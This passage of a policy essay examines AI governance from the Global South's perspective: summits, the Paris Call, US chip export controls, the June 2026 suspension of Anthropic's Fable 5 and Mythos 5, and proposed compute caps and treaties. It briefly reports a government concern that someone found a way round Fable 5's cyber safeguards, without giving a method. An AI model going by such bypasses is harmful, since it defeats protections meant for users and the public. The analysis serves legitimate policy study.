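Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that summit participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, as well as regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the summit, Mottley argued that safety and inclusion cannot be separated, because a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people.

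This counts against the idea that only rich countries worry about catastrophic risk. The evidence is limited, though, because the roughly 250 participants included companies, academics and campaigners as well as officials, and governments did not negotiate the text. The organisers also excluded military uses of AI, the subject on which the great powers are least likely to accept outside advice.

### The Paris Call

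Two weeks before Bridgetown, President Macron had gathered a much smaller group. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November started with six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

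The call remained open to new signatories, so their number depends on the date. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, the only African signatory at that point. By the Bridgetown summit, Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 from AI companies.

The signatories promise to develop common methods for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings, and warn one another about serious incidents. Companies agree to keep a way to shut down their models, including during training, and governments agree to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The French safety group CeSIA said the call was too weak. The call sets no level of risk at which a company would have to stop, and developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate".

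In a passage of the call relevant to the case of the hacked bank in Barbados, governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. The call justifies this as a way to protect the people affected and give AI companies legal certainty, but it does not promise anyone compensation.

In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before they can sell in a market. If large markets required this, a state like Barbados would get safer products without having to bargain for them. But a start-up in Lagos would also have to follow a text written by a handful of governments and the companies themselves. Cai and Guan describe a similar pressure from the EU's AI law, which countries outside Europe had no vote on but may have to follow.

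### Disagreements within the Global South

Cai and Guan sort developing countries into four types by what they can do and what they want. Most African Union members put development first. Southeast Asian states try to balance outside rules against their own. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are strong enough to want autonomy, and island states in the Pacific and Caribbean depend largely on templates from international bodies. Cai and Guan don't expect these countries to form a third power alongside the United States and China. They think the countries are more likely to cooperate loosely on particular problems, such as the price of computing power or data in local languages.

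The scheme helps counter the habit of treating the Global South as one bloc, but governments do not always behave as their category suggests. Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign the Finnish appeal for control of frontier models, while India and Brazil were not. Barbados, which the scheme places among the countries that borrow their rules, co-hosted the safety summit.

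Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions*, notes that the policies of India and Brazil also differ widely from each other, although the two countries signed a joint agreement in New Delhi. Brazil wants rights-based regulation with clear duties for large technology companies, while India treats the same companies as essential infrastructure and courts their investment.

Mishra's main criticism is that India wasted its turn as host. He writes that its government seemed content to secure "a seat at the global power table" and investment from companies it had previously criticised. The government signed the Pax Silica declaration on the sidelines of the summit. Chief executives had invitation-only sessions, while civil society had no platform of equal rank. The Tribune adds that the New Delhi declaration requires no reporting or verification and gives no institution clear responsibility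 for carrying it out.

The charge recalls India's nuclear history. India denounced the division of states into two classes and later won an exemption for itself. Singh and colleagues defend the summit because they think it showed that a developing country can set the terms of a major negotiation and get the great powers to agree. The signatures are impressive, especially after the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. But India got them with a text that committed nobody to anything and left out the word that had defined the series, so they are weak evidence that India can influence what the leading countries do.

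Joining Pax Silica is easier to defend, because India does not control the chips it needs and has reason to stay close to whoever does. Similar reasoning appeals to other countries. The coalition's American organiser mentioned a $50 million aid package for Panama and an economic zone in the Philippines, which are more tangible than anything the declarations have produced. A country that depends on such help will find it harder to vote against the United States on AI. China's offers of technology could have the same effect on other countries.

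### Speed and shared danger

Defenders of small forums reply that working through the UN is too slow. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it five months later, and the first safety institutes came out of it. UN members promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue in September 2024, took eleven months to create them, and held the first dialogue in July 2026. Such a delay matters because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates that the length of software tasks the models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

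The small forums have started initiatives quickly but have not been very good at making them last. Britain and the United States changed the purpose of their safety institutes within two years. The Paris Call set no common limit, even though it had few signatories to satisfy. A forum's size may matter less than whether the United States and China take part, since any rule on superintelligence needs both. Both signed at Bletchley and in New Delhi, where the text required nothing of them, and both stayed out of the Paris Call.

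The other reply is that a catastrophe would also harm countries that had no part in writing the rules, so they too benefit from rules that prevent one. Gill made the factual part of this argument before Bridgetown, saying that companies develop the models in a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

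This gives a poor country a strong reason to want limits on superintelligence, probably a stronger one than a rich country's, but it does not justify excluding the poor country from the decision. Nye's householder was entitled to make demands because the explosives next door endangered him too. A government with almost no means of dealing with a disaster has at least as good a claim to be heard on how much risk others may take.

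Both sides could get part of what they want if the United States and China agreed on limits first and then opened the text to changes from other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT in roughly this way, and other governments were able to change what the treaty promised them but not which states could keep nuclear weapons.

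## Who may use advanced chips and models

So far, the main limits on AI that developing countries have faced are American export controls. While diplomats argued over declarations, the United States decided on its own who could buy the chips used to train frontier models. For eighteen days in June 2026, it also decided who could use two of those models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department introduced a worldwide licensing system for these chips and for the weights of some of the most powerful closed models. The department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), set out the system in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which most people called the AI Diffusion Rule. Digital Policy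 Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with a cap.

| Group | What its members could buy | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Advanced chips with few limits | Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, Australia |
| Most other countries | Chips up to a national cap | India, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, and also Israel, Poland and Switzerland |
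| Adversaries and countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, and also Cuba, Venezuela, Zimbabwe, Sudan and Myanmar |

Poland and Switzerland were in the same group as Brazil, so the grouping did not simply separate rich countries from poor ones. But no country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia was among the 18.

The usual cap was the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips per country for 2025 to 2027. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington, and orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards it. A Kenyan university could therefore have bought as many chips as it was likely to afford. The cap mattered to countries that wanted very large data centres, such as India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, and it applied to them regardless of their record on smuggling.

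According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the aim was to reduce the risks from an unchecked spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters of chips. Some conditions went beyond that aim. American companies with the broadest permits had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country.

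In May 2025, days before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The official reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Protests from American partners and allies also played a part, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026.

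### The chip rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that can't import an advanced chip may still be able to rent one over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or buy one through a foreign subsidiary. Quartz (2026) reported in May on whether Chinese firms had bought Nvidia's best processors through subsidiaries after the United States stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The US Bureau of Industry and Security replied that such purchases had needed a licence since 2023.

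The new rule took effect on 19 November. Sellers of advanced chips anywhere in the world now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already served such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the products "super intelligence" chips, but they are the ordinary processors used in any large AI data centre.

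BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it thought buyers there might pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the sale. An American company can therefore get chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company cannot. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule came into force.

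Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The government told the industry to comply with the US chip rules, and Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026) says it planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington explained its requirements. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they had no proper records of who was importing the chips. He asked the United States for a list of importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

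Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips American companies make there go only to the United States. He would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). Five days later he said that tens of thousands of workers could be affected, that a common position among South-East Asian countries would strengthen their case, and that talks with Washington were continuing (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)).

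Singapore was more concerned about its reputation. Its government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*).

Queiroz (2026) warned in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* ("US restricts chip sales to Brazil") that the rule could affect private data centres and a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government wants to buy. He noted that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse each sale by its own security criteria, but is not an embargo. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026) reported that President Lula's government said it was assessing the effects.

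These replies are much milder than India's 1967 speeches against the NPT. Each of these governments wants American chips and investment, and has more to gain from getting a licence than from publicly criticising the hierarchy among countries.

### Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company considered it too dangerous for general release and instead gave access to about 50 partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing.

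Nearly all of these partners were American. Chaudhuri (2026) wrote in *Securing Access to Frontier AI* in mid-May that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with access, and that the White House had reportedly stopped Anthropic from extending access further.

On 2 June, after weeks of working with the US government, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) does not name the countries. The Financial Times named fourteen, citing one unnamed person, according to a news item quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. Twelve had been among the 18 allies exempt under the Diffusion Rule, and the other two were Switzerland and India. India was the only developing country on the list. Even if the list is right, Indian organisations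 may not have started using the model, because each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

The following week Anthropic launched two more models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was open to all users, while only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was built on Mythos, with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous cyber abilities. For a few days, ordinary customers abroad could use a restricted version of one of the world's best models.

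On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The US government was worried that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the method was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so under a clear law and on technical evidence. The government did not publish the directive or its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

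Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the directive, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the approval covered a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

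The directive treated Britain no better than Bangladesh, but the exemption let American organisations regain access four days before the rest of the world. The delay was trivial, but the order in which people regained access would matter a great deal in a longer crisis.

### Self-reliance or a trusted corridor

Indian writers drew different lessons. Kapoor and Zutshi, of an Indian institute that studies competitiveness, argued in the Economic Times on 22 June that being a large customer does not give a country control. India was Anthropic's second-largest market and had asked for access to Mythos to help protect its banks and telephone networks, but the directive interrupted that request. They did not blame Anthropic, which has to obey its own government. They wanted India to build research institutions that could support many competing AI laboratories. They thought the country needed ten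 laboratories like Sarvam, a promising one it already has.

They recalled that India had built its nuclear programme without reliable foreign help, but they thought the comparison with AI had limits. A nuclear programme can reach a threshold and stay there, whereas a country that catches up in AI this year may be behind again next year because the frontier keeps moving.

Chaudhuri, who works at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, had proposed a "trusted corridor" a month before the directive. The Indian and American governments would agree on the assurances that Indian users must give, and companies could then legally share their best models with those users. His precedents include the nuclear deal of 2005 to 2008, which needed a strong push from the White House because India is not a treaty ally. He also reminded American companies that India can make access to its market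 harder.

The corridor would probably help India sooner than building a frontier laboratory, which would take years and many chips, most of them imported. But it would help only India, leaving other developing countries just as dependent on what Washington and the companies allow.

The Indonesian writer Tuhu Nugraha prefers collective action. In *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy, he argues that poorer countries get less warning of new dangers and have no say in what counts as an acceptable risk. He proposes a Digital Non-Aligned Movement whose members would share early warnings about threats to banks, power grids and telephone networks, and bargain together for chances to test new models. This would cost less than building a frontier model, and the warnings would be useful even if the bargaining failed. However, the original Non-Aligned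 Movement split under pressure in 1995, and Malaysia and Singapore are already negotiating with the United States over chips.

No African country is among the fourteen on the Financial Times' list or the five that now need chip licences. African governments have mostly had less to lose from these controls because few have large data centres. Their problem is that many others get access to the best models before they do.

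### How AI controls differ from nuclear ones

Nuclear suppliers mostly control physical goods. When Canada stopped helping India's nuclear programme after 1974, the reactors it had already supplied kept running. A frontier model usually runs on the company's own computers and customers use it over the internet, so the company can withdraw all access at once. Chips are more like reactors, because a processor in a Malaysian data centre keeps working after the United States changes its export rules, although its owner may not be able to buy more.

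The Nuclear Suppliers Group also needs consensus to change its rules, whereas the June directive needed only a letter from one official to one company. Any nuclear supplier can refuse a sale on its own, but the buyer can then try another. Chaudhuri wrote that, as far as anyone knew, every company able to build frontier models was American.

The nuclear suppliers at least told buyers what they had to do, which was mainly to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. Nobody has set a comparable condition for access to frontier models, so a government in Jakarta or Nairobi has no standard to work towards. The directive of 12 June offered foreign users no way to qualify.

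Open-weight models give AI buyers a partial substitute that nuclear buyers lacked, since anyone can download them and no government can recall them. Most of the best ones are Chinese. Chaudhuri guessed that Chinese models were seven to eighteen months behind the American frontier, and noted that Indian developers were happy to build on the open ones, whatever strategists thought of China.

How much the lag matters depends on the use. A model from last year can probably answer a farmer's questions well, but it may be little help to a bank whose attackers have this year's model. Leicht's *Cut Off* makes a similar argument against relying on models that are merely good enough. Leicht also expects access to narrow without any ban, because running the best models takes a lot of scarce computing power and companies will have to choose whom to serve. Open models have a further weakness, since their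 developers can stop publishing new ones.

### Security or advantage

The security case for restricting Mythos is strong. Anthropic's partners used a preview of the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in software, and attackers with the same model could have found them too. Anthropic expected many competitors to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards, so defenders needed a head start. It chose partners whose software was widely used, and for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

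Giving partners a head start can benefit the people it leaves out. If a partner repairs an operating system, a clinic in Dhaka that uses it also becomes safer. But nobody repairs the clinic's own software, or the tax system that a local company wrote for the government of Bangladesh. The head start is also easier to defend if it is temporary. Anthropic said it wanted to make such abilities generally available once it had strong enough safeguards, but it gave no date.

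The case for the November chip rule is also reasonable, though limited. A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips abroad.

There is good evidence that the United States means to hold China back. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to build frontier models for civilian as well as military purposes. But the policy has not been consistent. According to Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences for certain chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case.

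There is much less evidence that the United States wants to hold back developing countries in general. The Trump administration says it wants the world to adopt American technology, and it dropped the caps that would have limited sales to most developing countries. The June directive shut out Britain and Canada too, at great cost to an American company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) reports that some observers see the directive as punishment for Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security, neither of which has to do with keeping countries like Kenya or Indonesia poor.

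The Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home does look like protection of a lead, and so does the November rule's exemption for American-owned data centres. BIS can point out that an American parent company is easier to punish if chips go missing. But that is a reason to check foreign buyers more carefully, and it would not justify refusing a Malaysian company that passed the checks.

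A government that acquires a power for security can also use it for other purposes. Leicht expects Washington to use access to models as leverage in unrelated disputes, as it already does with trade and intelligence. Losing access has the same effect on a country whatever the motive, but the motive determines how the country can respond. If Washington's real concern is smuggling, Brazil and Malaysia can address it with customer records and inspections. BIS must soon decide on licence applications from companies in both countries, and those decisions will be better evidence of its intentions than anything it has published.

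## Whether a norm against superintelligence bids would lock in the leaders

American export controls already stop some countries from matching American AI, without limiting what American companies build. A norm against superintelligence bids could extend that arrangement worldwide, or it could bind the leaders as well. No such norm has taken effect, so any judgement about its effects is an inference from the wording of proposals and from arithmetic.

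Whether a norm against superintelligence bids would lock in the leaders probably depends most on where the limit is set. If it is above the best models the leaders already have, other countries can eventually catch up, though it may take them a decade. A limit below those models would let the leaders keep using them, while other countries may never train models as capable.

### Three designs

A norm could let the leaders keep what they have and forbid others to match it, as the NPT does with warheads. It could set one ceiling for everyone. Or it could combine a ceiling with rollback, in which the leaders give up some of what they built before the norm began.

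| Design | Who gives up what | Who enforces it | What advantage remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders exempt | Others give up the chance to catch up; the leaders give up nothing | The leaders, through chip exports and access to models | Chips, trained models, unpublished methods, income, and freedom to go further |
| One ceiling for all | The leaders give up larger training runs; others give up the same option, which most could not use for years | An international body, probably one the leaders dominate | Chips, existing models, unpublished methods and income |
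| Ceiling with rollback | The leaders also retire some models or chips | The same body, which must also check that the leaders have done so | Unpublished methods, experienced staff and part of the income |

Export controls without any limit on AI development at home come close to exempting the leaders, which few people openly advocate. A permanent exemption would be harder on other countries than the NPT, because the leaders would owe nothing in return and could keep developing AI until one of them had superintelligence.

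A shared ceiling would restrict the leaders more than others in the short run, because they would have to cancel training runs they have already planned. But they would keep their chips, customers and unpublished training methods. Some of these advantages could grow, since a company could spend the income from its existing models on more chips.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting limits below what states already have. The treaty made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Their own draft does not go that far, since it would let companies keep running models larger than its ceiling. The naval treaty was also unequal, allowing Japan only three-fifths of the battleship tonnage it allowed Britain and the United States. Many Japanese officers resented this, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving.

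Rollback would probably be harder to verify in AI. Inspectors can count ships and chips, but a trained model is a set of files that can be copied, so nobody could be sure that a company had deleted every copy. The leaders could also share their unpublished methods, but that would bring everyone closer to what the norm forbids.

### Waslekar's inverse NPT

In *India's AI Gambit* (2025), Sundeep Waslekar, head of the Indian think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposed a shared ceiling designed with latecomers in mind. He wanted India to rally the Global South behind a cap of 10²⁸ operations on training, for an initial ten years with reviews every five. He called this an inverse NPT because it would constrain only a handful of very ambitious companies, mostly American and Chinese. He also proposed a cap of 10²¹ operations on inference, which means running a finished model, but did not say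 whether that applied to a single answer or to something longer.

Waslekar put the training cap at 100,000 times what India's models were using, which implies that those models used about 10²³ operations. If India's largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they would reach the cap in about 8.3 years, within the ten-year term. If they grow two and a half times a year, they would take about 12.6 years, and would still be at only about a tenth of the cap when the term ended.

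Without a cap, the gap would be much wider than tenfold. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 5,000 times the Indian figure. If both sides' training compute grows at the same rate, the ratio stays at 5,000. If the leader's grows fourfold a year and India's grows two and a half times, the ratio reaches about 550,000 after ten years.

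The cap was well above the largest models when Waslekar proposed it, but the leaders have probably closed much of the gap since. Companies seldom disclose the size of their biggest training runs, so the figures for 2026 have to be estimated. Epoch AI found in 2024 that frontier training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 used roughly 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ operations, and the leaders will reach the cap around the middle of 2027. Even if India's largest runs grew fourfold a year, India would reach the cap about six years after the leaders.

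India's growth could be less smooth than this. Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026) counted 38,000 AI chips in India in late 2025, against 110,000 in China and 850,000 in the United States, though the American figure is probably too low. If all the Indian chips were as good as Nvidia's H100 and trained one model for a hundred days, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency. That is about 3,000 times the computation used to train India's current models, but only a thirtieth of the cap.

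India could make its models much larger by concentrating the chips and money it already has, though this would take them away from other users. The last thirtyfold increase would require more chips, and Waslekar and colleagues ask the government only to at least double the number of chips by 2028. They estimate that about $20 billion could be available for AI and related technology in India, compared with about $1 trillion in the United States. Waslekar expected capital, energy, hardware and talent to hold India back more than any cap would.

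The cap limits the operations used in a run but not research, so companies could still gain ability by improving their methods. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, then in ten years a run at the cap could achieve what would take almost 60,000 times as many operations with today's methods. Researchers would publish some of that progress, which would help India, but the rest would belong to whichever company discovered it. The cap might also fail to prevent superintelligence, because nobody knows whether 10²⁸ operations would be enough to build it once methods had improved that much.

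The ten-year term of Waslekar's cap is a further risk for latecomers. The cap would not stop companies from buying chips, so the leaders could start a far larger training run as soon as it lapsed, just as India was catching up.

### The draft treaty from MIRI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI sets its ceiling at 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 times lower than Waslekar's. At fourfold growth, India would reach it in less than two years. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review, notes that proposals for international agreements generally favour lower thresholds than existing laws. Scher and colleagues chose a low number for safety, because nobody knows what size of training run becomes dangerous and because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

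But Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that were already above that ceiling in mid-2025. Their owners could keep using them and train them further, with up to 10²³ operations at a time. The owner of a large American model could therefore use as much computing to improve it as an Indian developer uses to build one from scratch.

Under the draft, a training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The developer would have to show its code and data to the agreement's technical body and use only methods on an approved list. India's 2025 models used about ten times the threshold amount of computation, so an Indian university training a Hindi model on that scale would need American and Chinese consent. An American company would need Chinese consent too, which is a real concession, but its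 own government would also have an inspector at the site.

Some of the terms are more favorable to smaller states. The technical body could allow larger runs for medicine, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considered safe, although either of the council's founding members, the United States and China, could veto this. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. The states on the council would fund the regular budget.

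The rules on chip factories are much stricter. Every state on the council would have to consent to any sale of machines that make AI chips, even between members. Scher and colleagues fear that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The fear is reasonable, but the rule would also make it hard for any country without chip factories to get them. China already keeps India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and would have a similar veto over these sales.

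An essay in a Carnegie Endowment collection suggests that India could gain bargaining power by packaging and testing CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. The draft would allow this, because it does not restrict trade between members in equipment for chips unrelated to AI.

Enforcement would repeat some of the NPT's inequality. Inspectors would monitor declared data centres in every member state, including the United States and China. But a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, would need unanimous approval from the council. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself, while Brazil could not. The two would also spy on each other, so the veto might not help either cheat the other, but other countries would have to rely on that rivalry continuing. The draft also allows lighter checks at sensitive sites such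 as military data centres, and Scher and colleagues admit that these could hurt the agreement if states saw them as unfair.

States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips, but they could still rent monitored ones over the internet unless the coalition blocked that too.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, someone else would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. If that is right, a treaty that exempted followers would not stay harmless for long. It also means that a ban would deny some followers an opportunity that was only a few years away.

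The power to change the ceiling later could matter as much as its starting level. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body's director could change it for thirty days in an emergency, but after that either founding member could veto the change. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), was based partly on the NPT and the chemical weapons convention. It proposed that member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit, which would give followers a regular chance to argue for a different one.

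### "Pacing the Frontier"

The American proposals with the most support inside AI companies set no fixed ceiling. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short letter to the US government. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

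The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Its signatories worry that competition puts any company that slows down alone at too great a disadvantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma.

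It is too early to say whether this would lock anyone out. The signatories all worked for leading companies and wrote to a single government, and "international" could mean every country or only the United States and China. The answer also depends on the kind of tool used. A reliable way to check what a data centre is computing would help a small country find out whether the leaders were keeping their word, while a way to track and disable exported chips would mostly help the leaders control everyone else.

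Around the same time, Anthropic called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is one of the cheaper ways to catch up. Anthropic has a fair complaint about companies copying its work without permission, but if pacing were combined with a crackdown on distillation, followers would lose a way to catch up, while the leaders would only slow down somewhat.

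### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive has since made a more definite proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has voluntarily begun with a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

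Under this plan, American companies would lose some time but keep their chips, models, methods and income, and the US government would enforce the rules. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants Washington to work with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The plan would therefore slow the leading companies without banning superintelligence bids, and it would deliberately preserve the American lead over China. This is hierarchical, but it isn't hypocritical, because Amodei openly states that aim.

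The American lead would also make the slowdown feasible. If China were still about six months behind and did not wait, each delay of 60 to 90 days could use up a third to a half of that lead. Washington would then have a reason to tighten chip controls further, including those on third countries such as Malaysia. If China accepted the same wait, the United States would stay ahead. Countries that are not close to the frontier would gain a little time to prepare for each new model, but they would get no help in building one and no say in the pace. These are inferences from the plan, and the bill that Congress eventually considers may differ. The prospects for legislation have improved because Democrats take control of both houses in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

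David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that a large company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that many small developers, which make custom models for business customers, could not afford them.

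Sacks is right that fixed costs are harder on small companies. An audit that OpenAI can easily afford could ruin a start-up, and a laboratory in Nairobi that wanted to sell in the United States might face the same bill. If the law covers only the most powerful models, most small developers would pay nothing, though a newcomer trying to join the leaders would still have to pay before it had much income. Sacks's argument does not apply to the waiting period, which costs nothing to a company that never trains a frontier model. VandeHei and Allen add that small models that anyone can download and alter carry risks of their own.

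People who want regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. When Anthropic talked in June about a pause, sceptics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also suspected a business motive. These suspicions are a good reason for people outside the companies to write the rules.

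OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It would let developers pass each successive threshold once they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a company that could not show that its safeguards were sufficient would have to stop, provided that someone independent judged the evidence. But the company in front would usually reach each threshold first, and if it passed, it alone would have the next level of capability until a rival also qualified.

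### Responses from the Global South

No government in the Global South seems to have responded publicly to MIRI's draft or to Amodei's plan. The closest thing to a response is the Indian report by Waslekar and colleagues. In its foreword, Pankaj Saran, a former ambassador, says that India needs a "level playing field" and describes the call for a ban on superintelligence as noteworthy. He thinks India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leaders in AI because it supplies many of their customers and much of their talent and data.

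Waslekar and colleagues want India to manage extreme risks and become a scientific power in AI. They say Indian scholars often argue that focusing on extreme risks distracts from access, affordability and control of data. They call this argument valid but think it neglects India's own security. For example, terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, and an outbreak would be especially dangerous in India because of its dense population and thin rural health services.

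A cap like Waslekar's would restrain the most advanced AI development while leaving India room to grow. MIRI's would soon block that growth, because India would have to stop training larger general-purpose models almost as soon as it began. Waslekar and colleagues speak for one think tank, not for the Global South or even the Indian government. But their report shows that someone can take the danger seriously and still have reason to object to a low cap.

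### Would a pause freeze the lead, or a race enlarge it?

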